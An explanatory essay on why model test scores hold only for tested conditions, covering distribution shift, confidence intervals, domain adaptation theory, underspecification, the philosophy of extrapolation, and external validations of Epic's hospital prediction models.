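# Matching development data to deployment conditions, and limiting performance claims to what was tested

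## What a test score measures, and the terms needed to read it

A predictive model is a computer program that uses facts about a case to estimate something unknown about it, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack or tomorrow's rainfall. In machine learning, developers fit the rule behind the estimate to past cases with known outcomes, rather than writing it by hand. They then run the fitted model on other past cases, compare its answers with what happened, and report a score, such as the percentage of cases it got right. Developers often score language models, which produce text, in much the same way, using questions and tasks with known answers.

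Hospitals, laboratories, weather services and companies choose models partly by their test scores, then apply them to cases that seldom match the test exactly. The patients may be older, the scanner may be a different make, or the data may come from a later year. Matching development data to deployment conditions means measuring these differences, testing under more realistic conditions where possible, and otherwise limiting the performance claim to what the test covered. Development data are all the data used to build and evaluate a model before release. Deployment conditions are the people, inputs, equipment, places, times, tasks and working practices present when the model is used after release.

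### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually split development data into three parts. The EU's AI Act defines each part, and the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page is close to ordinary engineering usage. Developers use training data to fit the model's "learnable parameters", the numbers that the fitting procedure adjusts. They use validation data to tune what the procedure does not adjust itself, such as the size of the model or the length of training. They use testing data for an independent evaluation, which should confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market.

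The separation is necessary because a model can do well on familiar cases without having learned anything useful. A program that stored every training case with its answer would make no errors on those cases but might do no better than guessing on new ones. Validation data have a weaker form of this problem. If a team tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best validation score, its choice partly reflects luck as well as quality. Test data give a fair score only if nobody uses them to make choices about the model. If a team uses the test score to improve the model and then tests again on the same cases, information about the test leaks into the design, which theorists call adaptive overfitting. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises consulting a test set as rarely as possible and keeping several.

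The word "validation" can be confusing because many people outside machine learning use it for the final test. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, a review of research on diagnosis from medical images, found that 58.7% of papers used the word for the tuning step alone. Medical researchers also distinguish two kinds of test. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* defines internal validation as testing on unseen cases from the same data set as the training cases, and so from the same hospital and period, and external validation as testing on outside data. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* recommends naming the exact procedure instead of writing just "validation" or "testing". A reader who sees the word alone in a product brochure should ask which procedure the seller means.

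### What the score estimates

A distribution describes which cases occur and how often. For a hospital, it includes the share of patients at each age and how often each combination of age, symptoms, test results and eventual illness occurs. Statisticians write it as P(x, y), where x is the model's inputs and y is the outcome. The support of a distribution is the set of cases with a non-zero probability. If a hospital never treats children, the support of its distribution includes no children.

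A test set is a sample from some distribution. The score on the sample is a known number, but the quantity of interest is the model's average error over all the cases that the distribution could produce:

expected error of model f = average of loss(f(x), y), with (x, y) drawn from P

Here the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, or some finer measure of how wrong the prediction was. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together let us estimate the expected error from the sample score. The test cases must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, they must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. By the law of large numbers, the score then approaches the expected error as the sample grows. Somewhat weaker conditions can also suffice.

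Expected error is defined over a distribution P, so changing P changes the quantity being measured, even if the model stays the same. A random held-out test therefore estimates performance on the distribution that supplied the test cases. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of one data set, the test cases represent only that data set's distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "generalization" for the step to new cases from the same distribution and "extrapolation" for the step to related problems and other distributions. Extrapolation needs separate evidence that performance stays stable across those problems and distributions.

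An anecdote in *Dive into Deep Learning* shows how much a test score can differ from performance in deployment. A start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it collected the healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. A random held-out test would have confirmed this accuracy, but the result would have been correct only for a population in which every healthy man is a student.

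### An example with two hospitals

Most real cases are less extreme. Suppose a company has built a risk model that predicts whether a patient will develop a certain illness, and has tested it on 2,000 patients at Hospital A. Hospital B now wants to use it.

| Age band | Test patients at Hospital A | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Share of Hospital B's patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 64 | 1,600 | 1,472 | 92% | 30% |
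| 65 to 79 | 400 | 320 | 80% | 50% |
| 80 or over | 0 | – | unknown | 20% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,792 | 89.6% | 100% |

The target population is the full set of cases to which a performance claim is supposed to apply, here Hospital B's patients. The tested range is the set of conditions with enough test cases to support an estimate, here patients aged 40 to 79 at Hospital A. Extrapolation is applying a result to cases outside that range. It is a matter of degree. Applying the result to a 70-year-old at Hospital B is a smaller extrapolation than applying it to an 88-year-old there.

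A careful company would report the 89.6% with a 95% confidence interval. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the test is like 2,000 tosses of a weighted coin. If the probability of success is p, the standard deviation of a single toss is √(p(1 − p)), and the standard deviation of the average over n tosses, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.896 and n = 2,000, the standard error is √(0.896 × 0.104 / 2,000), or about 0.0068. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and 1.96 × 0.0068 is about 0.013, so the interval runs from about 88.3% to 90.9%.

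This interval covers only sampling error at Hospital A. If the company drew many random samples of 2,000 patients from the same distribution and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on that distribution. The calculation assumes that the patients are independent, so 2,000 records from 700 people would need a wider interval. It also assumes that the company tested only one model on these patients. If the company tested twenty and reported the best, it could no longer claim 95% confidence for that model's interval.

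Halving the standard error takes four times as many patients, because the error shrinks with the square root of n. *Dive into Deep Learning* estimates that a margin of one percentage point either way requires about 10,000 test cases in the worst case, where a model is right about half the time. The Hospital A interval is nearly that narrow with 2,000 patients because the accuracy is far from 50%. The same formula gives an interval of 90.7% to 93.3% for the younger patients and a much wider one, 76.1% to 83.9%, for the 400 older patients.

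The interval does not account for any differences between the two hospitals, because its formula contains only p and n. The 89.6% accuracy is an average in which patients aged 40 to 64 have 80% of the weight, but they make up 30% of the patients at Hospital B. Reweighting the accuracies to Hospital B's age mix would fix part of the problem, but no accuracy was measured for a fifth of its patients. Hospital B may also use another laboratory, keep its records differently or see the illness more often. With 200,000 patients from Hospital A, the margin would fall to about 0.13 percentage points, but the company would know no more about Hospital B. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for science that relies on machine learning, warn that when the source of a sample is unrepresentative, a larger sample narrows the interval without reducing the bias, and so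 gives false confidence.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the development data and that of the deployment data. Researchers sort shifts by which part of the distribution moves and which part stays put. There are two ways to take P(x, y) apart:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. P(y) is how common each outcome is overall, and P(x | y) is the mix of inputs among cases with a given outcome.

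In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input. The standard example is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The pictures look different, but a picture of a cat is still labeled a cat. The different age mix at Hospital B is a covariate shift if patients with the same inputs run the same risk at both hospitals.

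In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. "Label" is the engineers' word for a recorded outcome, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists prevalence shift and prior probability shift as synonyms. Suppose 90% of patients with flu have both fever and a cough, as do 10% of the other patients in a doctor's waiting room. In October one patient in ten has flu, so out of 100 patients, 9 have flu and both symptoms, and another 9 have both symptoms without flu. A patient with fever and a cough then has a 50% chance of having flu. In January four patients in ten have flu, so the counts are 36 and 6, and the chance is 86%. The symptom rates in each group are the same in both months, but a model that learned the October odds will underestimate the risk in January.

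In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Someone who orders a "coke" in one region of the United States wants a particular cola, while someone in another region may want any soft drink. A program that learned the word in the first region will misread some orders in the second. Similarly, a radiologist might have labelled certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards, with no change in the image. Comparing the inputs alone would not reveal such a shift.

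These types of shift can overlap. In the flu example, P(y | x) also changed, from 50% to 86%, but this is label shift because the change came entirely from the number of flu cases. Some authors also count a change in P(x | y), with P(y) fixed, as concept shift, and the taxonomy in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) includes a class called "other shift" for whatever fits none of the definitions. A move from one hospital to another can easily involve all of these shifts at once. The definitions are still useful because each one is an assumption about what has stayed the same, and methods that correct a test score for a shift depend on that assumption.

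A shift does not have to make a model worse. If a third hospital treated only patients aged 40 to 64, and they resembled Hospital A's patients of that age, the model's accuracy there would be about 92%, better than its test score, even though the distribution had shifted. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it predicts that a deployed model's performance will drop continuously until its output is close to random.

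### Internal and external validity

Validity concerns whether the evidence supports the claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) defines internal validity as whether the evidence and study design warrant the claim within the setting studied, and notes that this is broader than the term's traditional use in studies of cause and effect. It defines external validity as whether the claim also holds for the people, circumstances, periods and working practices of the setting where the system will be used, and construct validity as whether the output measures what its name suggests. For example, a model that predicts a recorded diagnosis may not predict illness, because some ill people never see a doctor.

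The 89.6% score could lack internal validity, even as a measure of performance at Hospital A. Kapoor and colleagues describe a sepsis model from Epic, an American health software company, whose inputs included whether the patient had a prescription for antibiotics. Doctors typically prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis, so this input partly revealed the diagnosis and made the model's measured performance too high. A random split does not prevent this problem because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, it can leave the same artefact in both halves of the data. If the Hospital A test is free of such faults, the score has internal validity, but its external validity for Hospital B is still unknown.

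### Claims about a model and claims about a learning method

External validity also depends on what the claim is about. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish claims about a learned model, the function that training produced, from claims about a learning algorithm, the procedure that produced it, and from claims about patterns in the world. Their example of a claim about a model is a forecaster of city-level influenza outbreaks, which came within seven cases of the true weekly count in 83% of its estimates. Its developers meant medical centres to use it as it was, so external validity concerns whether the same forecaster would do as well in other years. Their example for a learning algorithm is a procedure that assigns refugees to resettlement sites. Tests on past American and Swiss data showed average gains in employment of roughly 40 to 70% over existing practice. Its developers recommended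 the approach to governments but didn't claim that anyone could deploy the model they had trained, so external validity concerns whether training and assigning in this way would work as well in other periods.

When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They cut the data into, for example, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat until every part has served as the test, and average the results. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression this average estimates the final model's error less well than it estimates the average error of models that the same method would produce from other training sets of the same kind. A researcher comparing methods wants that average error, but a hospital about to install one particular model wants that model's own error. The usual confidence intervals can also be too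 narrow, because every case is used for both training and testing and the errors are therefore not independent. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

The test at Hospital A used separate patients and a model that was already fixed, so its score measures that one model. The test is a single trial of the learning method. Hospital B might reasonably decline the model, use the same method to train a new one on its own records, and test the new model on its own patients, including those over 80.

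## Why a test result holds only for the conditions that were tested

Suppose Hospital B wants to buy the model instead of training its own, and uses the 89.6% accuracy at Hospital A to estimate how well the model will perform. That accuracy was measured on Hospital A's patients, so applying it to Hospital B requires an assumption about how the two hospitals are related, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

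### What the test guarantees

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality for averages of bounded quantities. For a test set of n cases from a distribution P, it gives

Pr(|test accuracy − true accuracy on P| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

for any margin t. To find the margin for 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t, which gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 2,000 cases this is √(3.689 / 4,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. The ordinary confidence interval at Hospital A was less than half as wide, at 1.3 points either way, because it made use of the observed accuracy and Hoeffding's bound does not. In return, Hoeffding's bound holds at every sample size and for every model, however complicated.

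When Hospital B uses Hospital A's result, it violates the assumption that the test cases come from P, the distribution that defines the true accuracy. The other assumptions, such as independent cases and a model fixed before the test, can still hold, but the inequality doesn't limit how much the model's accuracy can differ between the two hospitals.

### Two accounts that fit every tested patient

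Consider two accounts of the patients aged 80 or over. Perhaps illness follows much the same pattern in them as in younger people, and the model is right about 85% of them. Or perhaps frailty and long lists of medicines disturb the pattern, and the model is right about only 40%. Both accounts agree with the measured accuracies of 92% and 80% in the younger age bands. If those accuracies carry over to Hospital B, its overall accuracy is either

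0.30 × 92% + 0.50 × 80% + 0.20 × 85% = 84.6%

or

0.30 × 92% + 0.50 × 80% + 0.20 × 40% = 75.6%.

For a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, the difference is 900 wrong predictions.

The Hospital A test cannot favour either account. A result supports one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under that hypothesis. Nobody in the test was 80 or over, so each possible result is as probable under one account as under the other. The company can still give a range without choosing between them. Accuracy among the oldest patients must be between 0% and 100%, so overall accuracy at Hospital B must be between 67.6% and 87.6%, again if the other bands carry over. Even if the model made no mistakes on the oldest patients, its accuracy at Hospital B would be below its test score, because Hospital B has fewer patients aged 40 to 64, the group in which the model does best.

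### Bounds on the change in accuracy

A more general bound uses only the distance between the two distributions. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one set of cases:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets B of |P(B) − Q(B)|

The cases that a model gets right form one such set, so its accuracy under P and under Q cannot differ by more than this distance. Patients aged 40 to 64 make up 80% of the test patients at Hospital A and 30% of the patients at Hospital B, a difference of 50 points, and no other combination of age bands gives a larger difference. So even if the hospitals differ only in their age mix, the bound allows accuracy to change by as much as 50 points. With an accuracy of 89.6% at Hospital A, the bound guarantees only that accuracy at Hospital B is at least 39.6%.

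This bound is nearly useless, but the distance alone cannot give a better one. A model that was right about everyone under 65 and wrong about everyone else would score 80% at Hospital A and 30% at Hospital B. The bound has to cover that model because it does not use the accuracies the company measured in each age band. Differences in laboratories or record-keeping could only increase the distance.

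Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a distance twice as large, so their version of the bound would allow a change of 100 points here. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a form with the total variation distance itself. Both versions add a term for any change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that finite samples do not allow accurate estimates of this distance for arbitrary distributions. They therefore derived another bound, for a model that belongs to a known class of models, such as all rules of the form "predict illness above a certain age":

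error at B ≤ error at A + ½d + λ

An ordinary test estimates the error at A. The divergence d measures only the differences between the hospitals that matter to the class. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate at each hospital, and ½d is the largest gap between the two rates over all pairs of models. Hospital B could estimate this from its patient records without waiting to see who falls ill, though doing so adds a further error term that shrinks as the samples grow. λ is the lowest total error across the two hospitals that any single model in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the class works well at both hospitals, so success at Hospital A is a poor reason to expect success at Hospital B.

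The proof compares the company's model with the model that achieves λ, called h\*. At Hospital B, the error rate of the company's model is at most the error rate of h\* plus the rate at which the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement at Hospital B exceeds the rate at Hospital A by at most ½d. At Hospital A, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

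The new bound helps little with the age mix. Two age rules with thresholds at 40 and 65 disagree about exactly the patients aged 40 to 64, so ½d is again at least 50 points. The bound helps more where the distributions differ in ways that no model in the class can detect. But λ depends on outcomes at Hospital B that nobody has seen yet, so the hospital must estimate λ from other knowledge. For a spam filter that moves from one user to another, λ is probably small, because people mostly agree about what is spam.

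### Why no algorithm can fill the gap

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can avoid these terms in general, even by learning from Hospital A's labelled patients and Hospital B's unlabelled records together. In a hospital version of their construction, every patient at Hospital A has lived an odd number of days and every patient at Hospital B an even number. With the ages spread evenly, no age rule can separate the two groups, so d is close to zero, even though the total variation distance is at its maximum. Suppose also that nobody at Hospital A falls ill, and that at Hospital B either nobody does or everybody does.

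Covariate shift holds in both cases because no age occurs at both hospitals, so a single rule relating age to illness can fit them both. A learning method receives the same data in both cases, so it has no basis for producing a different model. Any model's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one case.

Covariate shift and a small divergence are therefore not enough to guarantee success. The same authors proved that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either if the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, with or without covariate shift. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) draws the same conclusion for methods that have no labels from the new setting. Labels from Hospital B would break the tie.

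The odd and even ages are artificial, but the same problem arises if some ages are very rare at one hospital rather than impossible, because samples of ordinary size would still miss them. Similarly, when real patient records have hundreds of inputs, hardly any two patients have identical records, so the assumption that patients with the same inputs have the same risk is almost impossible to check directly. That assumption is useful only if we also assume that patients with similar records have similar risks.

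Ben-David and colleagues also examined reweighting, in which developers give more weight to the training cases that most resemble the new setting. They constructed two problems in which the learning method receives identical data. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. These are worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that adaptation works in practice, but their theorems show that the data alone cannot guarantee it will.

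### Goodman's riddle

Philosophers call this difficulty the new riddle of induction. Nelson Goodman published it in 1955, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies it to AI tests. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time t is green. Goodman defined "grue" to cover green things examined before t and blue things not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one examined after t will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. The evidence fits both hypotheses equally well, so our preference for "green" must come from something other than that evidence.

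The two accounts of the oldest patients have the same structure, with age 80 in place of time t. Reynolds gives a similar example from law. A language model that does well on a test of legal questions may be able to reason about law in general. It may instead be good at answering questions about a text it is given, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three explanations fit the test score, but they lead to different expectations of how the model will do when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current law. Testing the model on more questions of the same kind would not help to show which explanation is right.

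Goodman answered that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions, while nobody has used "grue". This describes fairly well how people reason, but it helps little with a new model, which has hardly any history of successful predictions. Reynolds does not treat entrenchment as sufficient, and notes that other philosophers put more weight on background theory and causes. That emphasis seems right for the hospital. A doctor can doubt the 85% because, for instance, ageing kidneys clear drugs more slowly and so change what a blood test means, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect emeralds to turn blue.

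### Models with equal scores that behave differently elsewhere

Machine learning has a practical counterpart to the riddle. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with about the same test score. These models may differ greatly on cases outside the test, and the score is no basis for choosing among them.

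Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, people are susceptible, infected or recovered. If β is the rate of transmission, D the number of days for which a person stays infectious, and S the number of susceptible people in a population of N, the number infected, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. This difference can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, then β = 0.2 with D = 10 fits the data, and so does β = 0.6 with D = 2. But in a population of one million, about 153,000 people would be infected at the peak if the infectious period were ten days, and about 15,000 if it were two. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on which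 value of D the fitting procedure happened to start from, and some predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

They found the same thing in much larger models. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training images. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. The size of the effect depended on how the images were altered. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

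In a medical example, ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more from model to model on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). For two of the models, the match between predicted risks and actual disease rates was nearly identical on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different on the new one.

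In an underspecified problem, some of the models that score equally well on the ordinary test may work well in the new setting, but that test cannot identify them. A different problem arises when the data force the same flaw on every accurate model. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink with which surgeons had marked suspicious lesions. Because the ink reflected the surgeons' judgement, the most accurate model for those images had to use it, and retraining with another seed would not have helped.

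D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, recommend that developers of any applied model specify stress tests, which use unusual or deliberately altered cases to check particular requirements. Retraining the model with several seeds and comparing the copies on such a test will often expose underspecification. Copies that agree could still all share a fault, and changing the seed covers only a small part of the range of models that would fit the data.

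### What can justify an extension

Extrapolation can still be reasonable. The impossibility results leave open what connects the two settings, and people often know something about that connection. Reynolds lists four common sources of evidence: samples from the new setting, deliberate variation of features that might matter, background knowledge, and repetition at new sites or in new periods.

Knowing a mechanism can be enough to choose between explanations that fit the test data equally well. In the epidemic, suppose doctors observe that patients stay infectious for about ten days. Then only β = 0.2 fits the early growth, which rules out the forecast of 15,000. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists whose models inform policy use outside data in this way, including data on how often people meet. The mechanism must still operate in the new conditions, and the remaining forecast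 would fail if people began to stay at home.

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks give an example in *Causal Disanalogy I*, a chapter of their 1996 book on animal experiments. If concentrated sulphuric acid destroys a rat's tissue, we can expect it to do the same to a person's, because we already know what the acid does to organic matter. It is harder to infer from rats how years of weak exposure through acid rain would affect people, because the effects depend on details of the body that differ between species.

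Evidence that a relation holds across varied settings can also support extending it to an untested one. Suppose the company tests its model at twenty hospitals with different laboratories, record systems and patients. The relevant sample size is then twenty, however many patients each hospital contributes. If Hospital B is like another random draw from the same population of hospitals, the model is equally likely to perform worst at any of the 21, so the chance that it performs worst at Hospital B is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Unlike the confidence interval from Hospital A, this probability applies to a hospital where nobody has tested the model. It would be unreliable if the twenty were all teaching hospitals that had volunteered and Hospital B were a small rural one. And if none of the twenty treated anyone aged 80 or over, the tests would still provide no evidence about how the model performs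 for patients of that age.

A trend is more convincing if it has already predicted results outside the range used to fit it. At Hospital A, accuracy falls by 12 points from the younger band to the older one. If it fell another 12 points for patients aged 80 or over, accuracy would be 68% for that group and 81.2% for Hospital B as a whole. But a straight line fits any two points, so this trend is untested. With more patients, the company could use five-year bands, fit the trend to those under 75, and predict the accuracy for ages 75 to 79 before looking at it. An accurate prediction would reasonably support extending the trend another five years, but would give weaker support for predictions about people aged 95.

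The held-out range should also be one where the competing models make different predictions. If a forecaster held out the last week of an epidemic's early phase, exponential growth would predict it very well. That result would not help the forecaster choose between a version of the model that peaks at 15,000 and one that peaks at 153,000, because both predict the same growth in that week.

### The extrapolator's circle

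All these arguments assume some knowledge of the new setting, and getting that knowledge may be as hard as answering the original question. LaFollette and Shanks raised this objection to using animals to predict effects in people. They argue in *Causal Disanalogy I* that such a prediction is sound only if there are no causally relevant differences between the animal and the human. Researchers could be confident of this only after extensive controlled tests on people, which the animal tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

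Similar results in two species do not show that the causes are similar. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, give the example of phenol, a toxic compound that pigs, rats and people can all break down and excrete. Pigs process about 95% of it by combining it with glucuronic acid. People process only 12% that way and 80% by combining it with sulphate, and rats process 40% with glucuronic acid and 45% with sulphate. A researcher who knew only that all three species get rid of phenol would not know about this difference. Similarly, a developer cannot tell from equal test scores how two models will perform on images from a new camera.

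The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle and offered a way out in his book *Across the Boundaries*. He rejects the policy of assuming that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it should not. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, explains that this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Steel's alternative is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, identify the stages where the species are most likely to differ in ways that matter, and compare only those stages. The best stages to compare are late ones through which every effect on the outcome must pass. If the cause produces the same change at such a stage in both species, any earlier differences have not blocked its effect.

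Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. Researchers found that it causes liver cancer in rats, but did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and a trial that gave people aflatoxin would have been unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralised the poison much more effectively than rats or people did. Further studies of DNA damage, including some on human cells in the laboratory, also suggested that rats were the better guide to the effect on people. Researchers had therefore learned enough about people to choose between the two animals without running the full experiment on people.

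I find this a sound answer to the claim that the circle is unavoidable, but it depends on favourable conditions.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that people had already been exposed to aflatoxin, so there were human data to explain, whereas policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody in the new place has tried. His example is handing out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. If the new region has never had such nets, its records cannot show whether people will hang them over their beds or fish with them. Handing out nets to find out would mean running the experiment the extrapolation was meant to replace. Khosrowi suggests cheaper partial evidence, such as testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people how they would use the nets, though their answers may be unreliable.

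Steel's method works best when every effect passes through one late stage that researchers can examine. But a risk model like the company's, with hundreds of inputs, may detect an illness by many routes, and underspecification means that two versions with the same score may use different routes. Checking that one blood marker behaves normally in older patients would be useful, but it would not show how accurate the model is for them.

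The circle is less of an obstacle if a little data is available from the new setting. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, treats the problem as a matter of degree, in which the original study contributes less the more the evidence from the new setting establishes by itself. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, goes further and argues that framing the problem as external validity encourages poor reasoning about evidence. Hospital B can avoid that framing by first asking what it needs to know about its own patients, and then how much of that it can learn from the Hospital A test.

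Hospital B's largest gap in evidence is for patients aged 80 or over. If it tested the model on a random sample of 100 of them whose outcomes are known, it could measure an accuracy near 85% to within about 7 percentage points either way, which is easily enough to rule out 40%. These patients are a fifth of the total, so this uncertainty would move the hospital's overall accuracy by only about 1.4 points either way. The figures for the other four fifths would still come from the Hospital A test, provided that they carry over. If Hospital B instead tested the model on 2,000 of its own patients of all ages, it would have little need for the Hospital A result and almost nothing left to extrapolate.

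## How much performance has changed outside the tested conditions

Several American hospitals have run the test that Hospital B was considering, on models they had already installed. The best-known case is the Epic sepsis model, whose inputs included antibiotic prescriptions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model calculates a new risk score for each patient every 15 minutes so that staff can start treatment early.

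Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model, based on tests at three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

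Much of the gap may come from how sepsis was defined rather than from the change of hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that it measured something less useful. The study changed both the hospital and the definition of sepsis, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

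Other data give a better idea of how much the hospital matters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected results for the same version from nine hospitals in a single study. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. At the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, 12% of patients had sepsis, compared with 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. However, AUROC and sepsis rate were only loosely related, and one hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of just 0.60.

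In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. At its worst site, the new version scored 0.01 below Epic's reported range, and at two of the four it scored above that range.

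All four systems had already adjusted the model to their own records, so the result is evidence for Epic's method of local adjustment. The researchers could not tell how the unadjusted model would have performed. They also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, the AUROC of 0.82 covers only 70% of the patients who developed sepsis.

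The model did best at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. The researchers suspect that it detects infections patients arrive with more easily than those that develop during a long stay. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than expected.

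In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the unadjusted second version at three Boston-area hospitals, where it ran without showing its scores to staff. They first used the usual method, which counts each hospital stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead checked every hour whether patients with high recent scores developed sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62.

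That difference of 0.24 arose with the same model, patients and hospitals, yet it is larger than the gap between Epic's and Michigan's figures for the first version. One reason is that half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. A reader should therefore check that both tests scored the model the same way before blaming new conditions for a lower score. The average of 0.86 also included a much lower AUROC of 0.75 for patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases.

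### Other hospital models

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the last column shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing disappeared.

| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside tests | Range across outside tests | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 3% |
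| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | one study | 3% |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 13% |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 33% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 42% to 55% |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 56% |

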